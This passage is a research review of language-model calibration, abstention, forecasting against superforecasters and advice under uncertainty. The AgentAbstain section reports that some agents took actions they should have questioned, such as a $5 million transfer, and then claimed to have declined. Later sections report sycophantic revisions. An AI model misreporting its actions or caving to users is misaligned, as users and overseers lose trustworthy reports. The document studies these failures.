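| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 41.8% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Both calibration and ranking improved on the new questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The trained agents' estimates were still crude: they had learned to sort answers into likely and unlikely, with few estimates in between. Their ECE and Brier scores were nearly identical, as happens when almost every estimate is close to 0% or 100%.

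Xuan and colleagues next replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with a live search service, which returns messier results but more of the answers. The smallest agent's accuracy rose from 37% to 76%. They report that the trained agents were still better calibrated than the others, so the benefit of training persisted despite a large change in both the tool and the base rate.

They also trained an agent that solves mathematics problems with code, with more modest results. On problems from the 2024 AIME, its ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.57. The agent was still badly overconfident on these hard problems after training, though running code may reduce a model's confidence.

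### Training on how the attempt ends

In all of those experiments, a checker could compare the agent's result with a short answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains confidence on longer tasks, where many sequences of actions can succeed and it may be impossible to tell whether a single step was correct. It therefore scores each step by the outcome of the whole attempt.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, makes six attempts at each task. At every step, it writes an action and the probability that the current attempt will succeed. Each step earns 1 minus the Brier score of that probability, judged against the outcome of the whole attempt, so 80% confidence earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. The full reward also includes success at the task, a small bonus for formatting the probability correctly, and a term that discourages extreme or identical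 estimates.

The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which the agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts. Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the error of a control trained only to use the right format stayed at 0.43. The agent's success rate hardly changed.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which means failed attempts were about four times as long as successful ones. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the worst was no better than that constant estimate.

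The length of failed attempts also distorts AUROC. A rule that ignores the task and lowers its confidence with each step ranks steps about as well as the trained agents or better, because late steps mostly belong to failures. The first three steps give a fairer test, and they show that the agent had learned something beyond the base rate. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the share of the 10% highest-confidence steps that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

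The separate figures for tasks and attempts showed earlier that the agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, not which attempts. Its predictions improved even at the first step, before the environment had responded to anything. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at this step every time when it always chose its most likely output. After training, AUROC at the first step was between 0.64 and 0.70.

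The reward design helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the agent can earn more by lowering its confidence at every step, without noticing anything about the individual attempts. If two of the six succeed, an agent that can't tell them apart does best by stating 33% throughout. To earn more, it has to find signs that distinguish the successful attempts, and there may be few in the early steps.

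Agents may be able to learn more in other environments. When an agent was trained with the same method on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, its AUROC for attempts at the same game improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, though not over the whole game. The method therefore works in a second environment. But because this agent practised on TextWorld itself, the experiment didn't test whether an agent trained on household chores would judge its success at adventure games any better.

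None of these experiments trained a model's confidence on short questions and then tested it on long agentic tasks. Xuan and colleagues come closest, but they trained agents that already used search and tested them on questions with short answers. Kaddour and colleagues tested finished models on long tasks, but did not compare copies of the same model with and without calibration training.

### Knowing when not to act

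An agent has more to decide about abstaining than a model answering a quiz, because it may discover the reason to stop only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks for a seat before cancelling. Some agents cancelled the flight first, found no suitable replacement and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

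The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as abstaining. A model gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and abstains on the other. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%.

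| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best score, one by completing more tasks and the other by stopping more often. Across the 17 models, how well a model completed tasks barely predicted how well it recognized when not to act. If the two abilities were unrelated, a model with the average scores would get both tasks right about 48% of the time, close to the actual 46%. Newer models have not improved consistently. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but became somewhat worse at stopping.

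Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs right) and worst at handling conflicting evidence (28%). They did about equally well whether the reason for stopping was visible at the start or appeared later. When it appeared later, in 74% of the failures the agents carried on after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful either. They declined 63% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and 62% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and it failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the cases that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. This was less common than simply going ahead (19.7%), but it is worse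 for a user who relies on the message.

Most of these tasks test whether an agent notices something wrong with the request or the environment. Like the unanswerable questions used to train Abstain-R1, they don't test whether it declines a sound task that is probably too hard for it. Liu and colleagues also describe a concurrent study, *Agentic Abstention*, that makes some tasks in existing benchmarks impossible, for example by removing the product an agent has to find in an online shop. It measures how quickly agents stop as well as whether they do, which matters when each extra step costs money or risks damage.

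Benchmarks that score only completed tasks can make this problem worse, just as trivia benchmarks do when they reward guessing. *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that such scoring biases agents towards compliance. Liu and colleagues describe the paper's remedy as a checkpoint before each tool call. The checkpoint blocks the call if the request is incomplete, a fact needs checking or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask for what is missing, check the fact or hand the task over.

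A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent should ask the user a question. An agent may be unsure because an online shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore prompted agents to give two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for doubt about the request. If the doubt passed a set threshold, the program made the agent ask for clarification.

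Matsnev tested this on versions of ALFWorld and an online-shopping benchmark in which half of the requests lacked a necessary detail. On ALFWorld, the F1 score for asking at the right times, averaged over five models, was 73% higher than with one confidence figure per step and 36% higher than with a method that let the agent see its earlier confidence figures as it worked. The agents needed no further training.

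## Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

An agent that estimates its chance of success before starting a task is forecasting, but only about its own work. People also want forecasts of elections, court rulings and prices, which differ from trivia questions because the answers don't exist yet. Reading the news can reduce the uncertainty due to missing information (epistemic), but not the uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric).

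Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, gave models excerpts from news articles published at least a month before each outcome. The excerpts raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, but the gains levelled off after about five. Either the remaining uncertainty was hard to remove or the search had already found the most useful articles.

A model can answer a forecasting question from memory if the outcome is in its training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether models could forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on events from before their training data ended and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions weren't much harder. The models were mostly remembering the earlier outcomes, so a fair test of forecasting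 needs events that happened after training.

### Why "I don't know" is a poor forecast

Suppose a shipping company asks whether dockworkers will strike next month, and one in five similar disputes has led to a strike. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure would abstain, because even "no" is only 80% likely to be right. The company would then lack the 20% estimate, which it needs to decide whether to spend $100,000 rerouting its ships. If a strike would cost it $1 million, a 20% chance means an expected loss of $200,000, so it should reroute. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $50,000, less than the cost of rerouting.

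The Brier score also reflects this difference. If the company treats "I don't know" as a 50% chance, the score is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Stating 20% for every such dispute gives an average score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A forecaster who could tell the more dangerous disputes from the others would do better still.

In *LLMLagBench* (2025), refusal rates on questions about events after each model's training data ended ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusing is sensible if the user wants a fact, but a model can sometimes still estimate probabilities. For example, the paper discusses a question about which of two players won a tennis semi-final, and a model that knows nothing else can give each player a 50% chance.

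Training can also encourage models to avoid making forecasts. Chandak and colleagues trained a model with the reward used in RLCR, and it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 points on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". When the researchers added another point for a correct answer, the expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.11, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. Xuan and colleagues' reward for search agents is identical when both of its weights are 1.

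### How models compare with professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about future values in data series such as share prices. Others come from forecasting platforms, including *prediction markets*, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of each event's probability.

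By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

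Metaculus' *FutureEval* makes a more direct comparison because professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. The organizers compare the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. In the table, which uses figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant |
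|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots had nearly caught up with the professionals by 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the bot team did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few questions of each type to be sure.

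Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. These systems are usually specialized, and general models are about six months behind. It is still unclear how well they do on less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

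These rankings show how good the forecasts are overall, but not how much of that comes from calibration and how much from discrimination.

### Separating calibration from accuracy

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, using only the question and its rules. It got 69% of them right, compared with the 60% it would have got by always answering "no". Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12. Its forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave less than a 10% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave more than a 90% chance happened only 70% of the time.

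Claude's Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating the base rate of 40%. Nel's grouped results imply that Claude's ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones improved the score by about 0.034, but its calibration errors worsened it by about 0.020. Perfect recalibration would therefore have more than doubled Claude's advantage over the base rate.

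Nel also reports much worse calibration for four other models, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But the results for at least one of them, GPT-5.2, seem to reflect a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for a yes/no answer and then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. If those figures had been its probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "yes" almost every time and got about 40% right, but it got 65% right. It probably often answered "no" and gave its confidence in that answer, which the scoring then counted as confidence in "yes", making its calibration look worse than it was.

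### Training a model to research and forecast

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to gather evidence before forecasting. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. The training used 2,113 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved after the model's release. For each question, the model could search the web, read pages and retrieve economic data. Filters were meant to remove anything published after a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the outcome was known.

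The reward was 1 minus the Brier score. A forecast of 50% always earned 0.75, but submitting nothing earned 0.55, so the reward strongly discouraged abstaining. The share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%.

The small trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 later questions, without access to market prices. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 0.273 and 0.286. The trained model cost about 5% as much to run as Opus. But it led Opus by only 0.002, and Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

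None of the five scored better than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. For the trained model, this means that calibration errors worsened its score at least as much as telling likelier events from less likely ones improved it. The market price at the cutoff scored 0.189, so the events were far from unpredictable. The questions were still difficult, since the researchers excluded those with market prices below 10% or above 90%.

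Training improved calibration more reliably than the overall score. Afifi and colleagues measured ECE in three settings:

| Information available | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no market prices | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| Market prices visible | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| No search, no market prices | 0.170 | 0.103 |

ECE fell at least as much without search as with it, so learning to research better can't be the main reason for the improvement. The model may have learned mostly to state more sensible probabilities from what it knew.

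Access to market prices made a bigger difference than training. Models with access had Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own score, and none reliably beat it. A model can therefore get a good Brier score and a low ECE by copying the market price, so high rankings on market questions are harder to interpret when a system can look up the price.

Other training has improved calibration without giving a model an advantage in accuracy. Afifi and colleagues describe an experiment by Turtel and colleagues (2025) in which a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on about 10,000 real questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with about half the calibration error. Sarfati and colleagues point out that models trained to forecast can also be accurate but poorly calibrated.

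### Transfer between kinds of forecast

These models were trained and tested on the same kind of question. Chandak and colleagues tested whether training on one format helps with another. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each: one on yes/no questions from a prediction market, one on open-ended questions written from news stories, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and one on an equal mixture of the two.

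Scores for open-ended forecasts use RLCR's reward, so higher is better and stating zero confidence earns zero. The original model scored −0.009. Training on open-ended questions raised this to 0.086, and training on a mixture of open-ended and yes/no questions raised it to 0.065, but training on yes/no questions alone raised it to only 0.004. Yes/no forecasts improved after training on yes/no questions or the mixture, but not after training on open-ended questions alone.

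Yes/no and open-ended forecasting questions require different skills. A yes/no question names the event, so the model only has to judge its probability. An open-ended question also requires the model to think of possible answers, and even its best guess may be unlikely to be right. Practice on trivia may not prepare a model for either format if practice on one doesn't prepare it for the other.

Recalibration can also fail to carry over from one source of forecasts to another. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard corrections made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform not used to fit them. The paper's own method, which uses a small separate model to predict a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one, remained effective. A wide range can express that the model knows little about a question (epistemic uncertainty), separately from how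 random the event is (aleatoric uncertainty). A narrow range around 50% would suit a coin toss, for example.

Sometimes a model's level of confidence transfers but its ability to rank cases by likelihood doesn't, which is the opposite of the usual result on short questions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models learned to predict whether evidence would support scientific hypotheses. When researchers trained a classifier on two fields and tested it on a third, it kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained version's performance, measured by Brier score. It still used a suitable range of probabilities but could no longer rank the hypotheses well. About half of the hypotheses were supported, and the trained models' average forecast moved close to that share. A level of confidence learned in one field will suit another if the base rates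 are similar, but ranking hypotheses requires knowledge of the field.

### Transfer between forecasts and facts

The best evidence of transfer between forecasts and facts comes from OpenForecaster-8B, the final model trained by Chandak and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes/no questions. They tested the resulting model without search on SimpleQA's obscure facts, GPQA-Diamond's expert science questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They report that it was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B on all three. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false answers, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

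This tests transfer, because the model was trained on forecasts and tested on settled facts. However, open-ended forecasts are hard, so the model may only have learned to lower its confidence on everything. In the comparison of question formats, Qwen3-8B got only 19% of open-ended forecasts right before training and 22% afterwards. Lowering confidence on everything would be enough to improve calibration on SimpleQA. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are a better check, because a model of this size gets more of their questions right.

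The comparison with the original model also can't show whether training on forecasting questions mattered. The improvement might have come from the reward for calibration, in which case training on trivia questions would have worked equally well. To find out, researchers would need to train another copy of the model on trivia questions with the same reward.

No published experiment seems to have trained confidence on factual questions and tested it on forecasts. Steyvers and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar subjects, but all the questions had settled answers. The closest result in people is that brief generic training modestly improved students' football forecasts.

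Skill with established knowledge may not be enough for forecasting. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, but was right only 49% of the time about whether a described advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also substantially overconfident.

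But GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on advances published before its training data ended. The questions may depend on details too specific to answer easily even in hindsight, which would make them a poor test of forecasting. The study also compares finished models, so it can't show the effect of confidence training on facts. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger from forecasts to facts than from facts to forecasts, but it comes mainly from one model and concerns calibration more than discrimination.

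## Advice, and whether a model acts on its own doubt

A probability is a good answer to a forecasting question, but someone who asks for advice also relies on the adviser to judge whether an answer is worth giving. A financial adviser who sensibly thinks a share price is as likely to fall as to rise, but recommends buying anyway, is using a bad decision rule. Language models can make the same mistake, and a test that scores only their stated probabilities will not detect it.

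### Market advice with real and invented data

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 leading models to act as an analyst whose client wants to know whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. The direction of a share price over such a short period is close to a coin toss. The model could search the web, say that nobody can reliably predict the outcome, or give the client a probability, which Aggarwal counted as committing to an answer. The study tested 40 cases with different amounts of data.

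| What the model saw | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same panel, but for a different asset | 3.5% |

The stated probabilities barely moved. Their average distance from 50% was 4.7 points with no data and 7.7 points with the full panel.

In a further experiment on 24 market events, the models committed more often when given more data, even if the data was false. They committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators with figures from another date, and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false.

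The models behind these averages differed widely. Only Anthropic's three models reacted strongly to the fuller panels. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full one and 71% with invented indicators. Four models never committed (though one of them mostly gave unreadable replies), three nearly always did, and two reacted weakly. A model's rate also depended heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the full panels in this experiment but on 86% of those in another set, about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels in this experiment and none in the other set.

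It is debatable how serious this failure is. Telling a client there is a 52% chance counts as committing, even though that is a reasonable forecast for something close to a coin toss. With the full panel, only 7.5% of replies gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, so about six in seven commitments were cautious. The forecasts were still slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 rather than 0.25. The models mostly predicted that recent price trends would continue, and in these cases they often didn't. Because the models agreed with each other about 90% of the time, their 257 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, and they might have done better in a different period.

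When Aggarwal told the models to classify an unpredictable question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. After calling a question unpredictable, with or without the panel, they committed in only 4 of 910 cases. An instruction to make this check lowered the overall rate of committing from 54% to 10%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 48%. Asking whether a question is unpredictable may itself hint that it is. But the check didn't measurably worsen their results on questions that the panel could settle, so the models hadn't simply become reluctant to use data.

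### From dice to markets

If a model can already tell which questions are unpredictable, training may only need to connect that judgment to its decisions. Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate worked reasoning that ended in a decision. The 540 training cases were synthetic, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included a panel of irrelevant figures. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel did determine the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw data.

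On the original 40 market cases, the trained model never committed, whatever data it saw. Zero out of 40 is compatible with a true commitment rate of up to about 9%. The model answered every matched question that the data could settle. But when it saw two prices, it asked for a web search in 27 of the 40 cases, even though no search can reveal a future price.

Aggarwal then tested the model on questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. The score was the percentage of unpredictable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable questions it declined. A perfect model scores 100, and one that declines everything scores 0. The table shows three training runs of the same recipe, each tested with one format that asked for reasoning and one that didn't.

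| Training run | Crypto, reasoning | Crypto, none | Sport, reasoning | Sport, none | Weather, reasoning | Weather, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 4 | 83 | −8 |
| 2 | 88 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 88 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When the model could reason before answering, the training transferred well to all three subjects. The training set included 24 sports cases, but transfer to sport remained strong after Aggarwal removed them and retrained the model.

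A model could get these scores by declining every question about the future. To rule this out, Aggarwal wrote answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered. The trained model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. It may still have relied on words such as "fair" and "covered", although the market questions contained no such words.

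Without room to reason, two of the three runs lost most or all of their ability to separate the two kinds of question. They mostly replaced refusals with pointless web searches, and rarely committed. A variant trained without the sports cases failed in a more worrying way. In one of its four runs, the model committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities that averaged 18.5 points from 50%, further than the leading models' forecasts had been.

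Aggarwal concludes that the learned restraint holds only when the model can reason. The original 40 cases cast some doubt on this. Their prompt asked for the decision first and one sentence of reasoning last, so the written reasoning can't have guided the decision, yet the model never committed. The formats also used different sets of questions, as Aggarwal acknowledges, so something other than the missing reasoning may have contributed to the difference between them.

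Training the model to follow a decision rule also made its stated confidence less accurate. The worked examples in the training used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. When the format left no room for reasoning, the model averaged 84% confidence on answerable questions but got 57% of them right.

This is unusually direct evidence that restraint learned on toy problems can carry over to questions about money, but it comes from one independent researcher and one small model. Aggarwal compares the trained model with the 12 leading ones, but not with its own behaviour before training. It might already have been cautious, since some leading models never committed in the invented-data experiment. The sports and weather questions have no recorded outcomes to confirm that they were unpredictable. The weather panel included a real forecast of the chance of rain, so a model that repeated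 it may have been giving good advice.

### Accepting work that is too hard

A model can also make poor decisions because its probabilities are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose a set of tasks for which each model's success rate was half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

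All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after failing repeatedly. But their decisions were close to rational given those estimates. Nearly all of them fitted a simple rule, which was to accept a contract when the stated chance of success was above some threshold.

These thresholds reveal how a model values money. If *w* is its current profit, *u*(*w*) is the value it places on that profit and *p* is its threshold, then a model exactly at the threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining:

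*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If every dollar is worth the same, *p* is 50%. The models' *p* was higher, so they were risk-averse. This partly compensated for their overconfidence, because a model that overstates its chances makes better choices if it also requires better odds.

Some models learned to decline more often. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet became more selective by using information it already had, as its estimates had not become better at separating tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

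The models had to decide without extended reasoning, because they could otherwise have solved the task before estimating their chances. Barkan and colleagues therefore also tested longer programming tasks, asking for an estimate after every tool call. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell in newer models, but they used harder tasks and had a separate agent make the estimates, so the results don't directly conflict.

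### Stakes that do not change the decision

The contracts always had the same stakes, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 10, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when confidence is above 91%. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same.

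The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. The table shows scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The scores are averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model's own decisions | Score, threshold applied externally |
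|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The external rule helped all ten models, so they had not made full use of the information available when deciding on their own. But none of them beat always abstaining, which scores zero. Their confidence was still too high, and much of the gain probably came from answering fewer questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

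Models respond better when the prompt states the confidence threshold than when they have to work it out from a penalty. Kumaran and colleagues told models to seek help whenever their confidence was below a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen followed the rule reasonably well. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 rewordings they tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at the highest threshold. An agent's caution can therefore depend on wording that a user would consider equivalent.

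### What stated confidence predicts

A later experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence is closely tied to its decision to give or withhold an answer, but less closely to whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence before being told what would follow. The models then saw their answers again and chose whether to show them to a user or replace them with "I don't know".

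In four models without extended reasoning, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted whether the model would withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with only 0.02 for token probabilities. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold but barely predicted which were wrong. Four reasoning models showed the same gap between predicting withholding and predicting correctness.

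This result is compatible with the finding that models ignore stakes, because a model may withhold the answers it rates lowest and still use the same threshold whether a mistake loses one point or a hundred. But the result complicates the case for confidence training. Rewards such as RLCR's make a model's stated confidence match correctness better, but Kumaran tested models without such training, so it is unclear whether the training would also improve their decisions.

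Models' other decisions match their stated confidence less well. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to forecast events from Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and told them to bet according to their beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against their forecasts. They had bet perfectly or almost perfectly on a coin toss, so they understood the task. Seeing the market's odds might reasonably move a model's forecast towards them, but that would justify a smaller bet, not a bet on the other side.

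Pal and colleagues also gave the models TriviaQA questions and a search tool to use when unsure. Models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some the relationship was close to zero. Across the experiments, models with better calibration were hardly more consistent in their actions (an average correlation of 0.17). This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven models. The models may also have acted on some internal confidence that none of the measures captured.

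### When the user disagrees

People who ask for advice often question it. A good adviser is more willing to change a doubtful answer than a well-supported one, especially if the objection contains no new evidence. Pal and colleagues tested models on this by telling them that their answers were incorrect, whether or not they were. The models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they had been confident in, but they also abandoned some of those and defended some they had doubted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did no better than much smaller open models.

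Asking three open models to include a confidence figure in their original answers made them more consistent. On a scale from −1 to 1, consistency rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

A related approach records the model's confidence before the user can influence it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a separate model call to write down an agent's claims and its confidence in each before the user replies. The agent then receives this record with the reply and some rules for when to revise its claims. The paper reports fewer sycophantic revisions. It also compares this method with a version that expresses confidence in words instead of numbers, but that version has different revision rules too, so the comparison doesn't show whether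 the numbers themselves helped.

### From medical exams to consultations

Medicine is a good place to study advice because a diagnosis, like an exam answer, can be marked right or wrong. But an exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a patient may begin with "I have a stomach ache". A model therefore has to judge whether it knows enough about the patient as well as enough medicine.

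*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence on three sets of cases. MedQA comes from medical licensing exams, and the researchers removed its answer options so that models had to name the diagnosis. MediTOD contains conversations between doctors and patients, and DDXPlus contains synthetic patient records, which the researchers turned into conversations. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information, and asked for a diagnosis at each stage.

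Accuracy rose steadily as the models learned more, so average confidence should have risen too. For Llama 3.1, the table shows how many measures had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy over the six stages.

| Cases | Measures that rose with accuracy, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| MedQA, exam cases | 20 |
| DDXPlus, conversations from synthetic records | 5 |
| MediTOD, doctor–patient conversations | 1 |

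Six stages is a small sample for a correlation, and about one measure in 20 would pass by chance. Even so, the difference between exams and conversations is large. Only a plain request for a confidence from 0 to 100 passed on all three sets. The same request also worked on all three for GPT-4.1, but asking that model to list several possible diagnoses with confidences worked much less well.

Rising average confidence doesn't mean that a model can tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. The best type of confidence measure for telling them apart depended on the cases. Stated confidence did best on the two sets of conversations but poorly on the exam cases, where agreement among sampled answers did best. One measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on DDXPlus. A hospital that chose its confidence measure using exam questions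 could easily choose the wrong one for consultations.

Medical language causes some of these failures. Llama gave a low probability to the first fragment of one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", but the rest of the phrase was almost certain to follow, so the average probability was 75%. Agreement between answers can also mislead. A model may keep answering "flu" for a patient with only a fever simply because flu is common.

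Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method that checks how complete the patient's information is. The model makes a diagnosis, looks up its usual symptoms in medical texts, marks each one as present, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and states a confidence based on the result. In the paper's example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, but the model gives only 30% because several decisive symptoms haven't come up. On DDXPlus with Llama, MedConf's AUROC was 0.13 higher than the average of the 27 other measures. The model can also use the missing symptoms to choose its next question, which it couldn't do with a probability alone.

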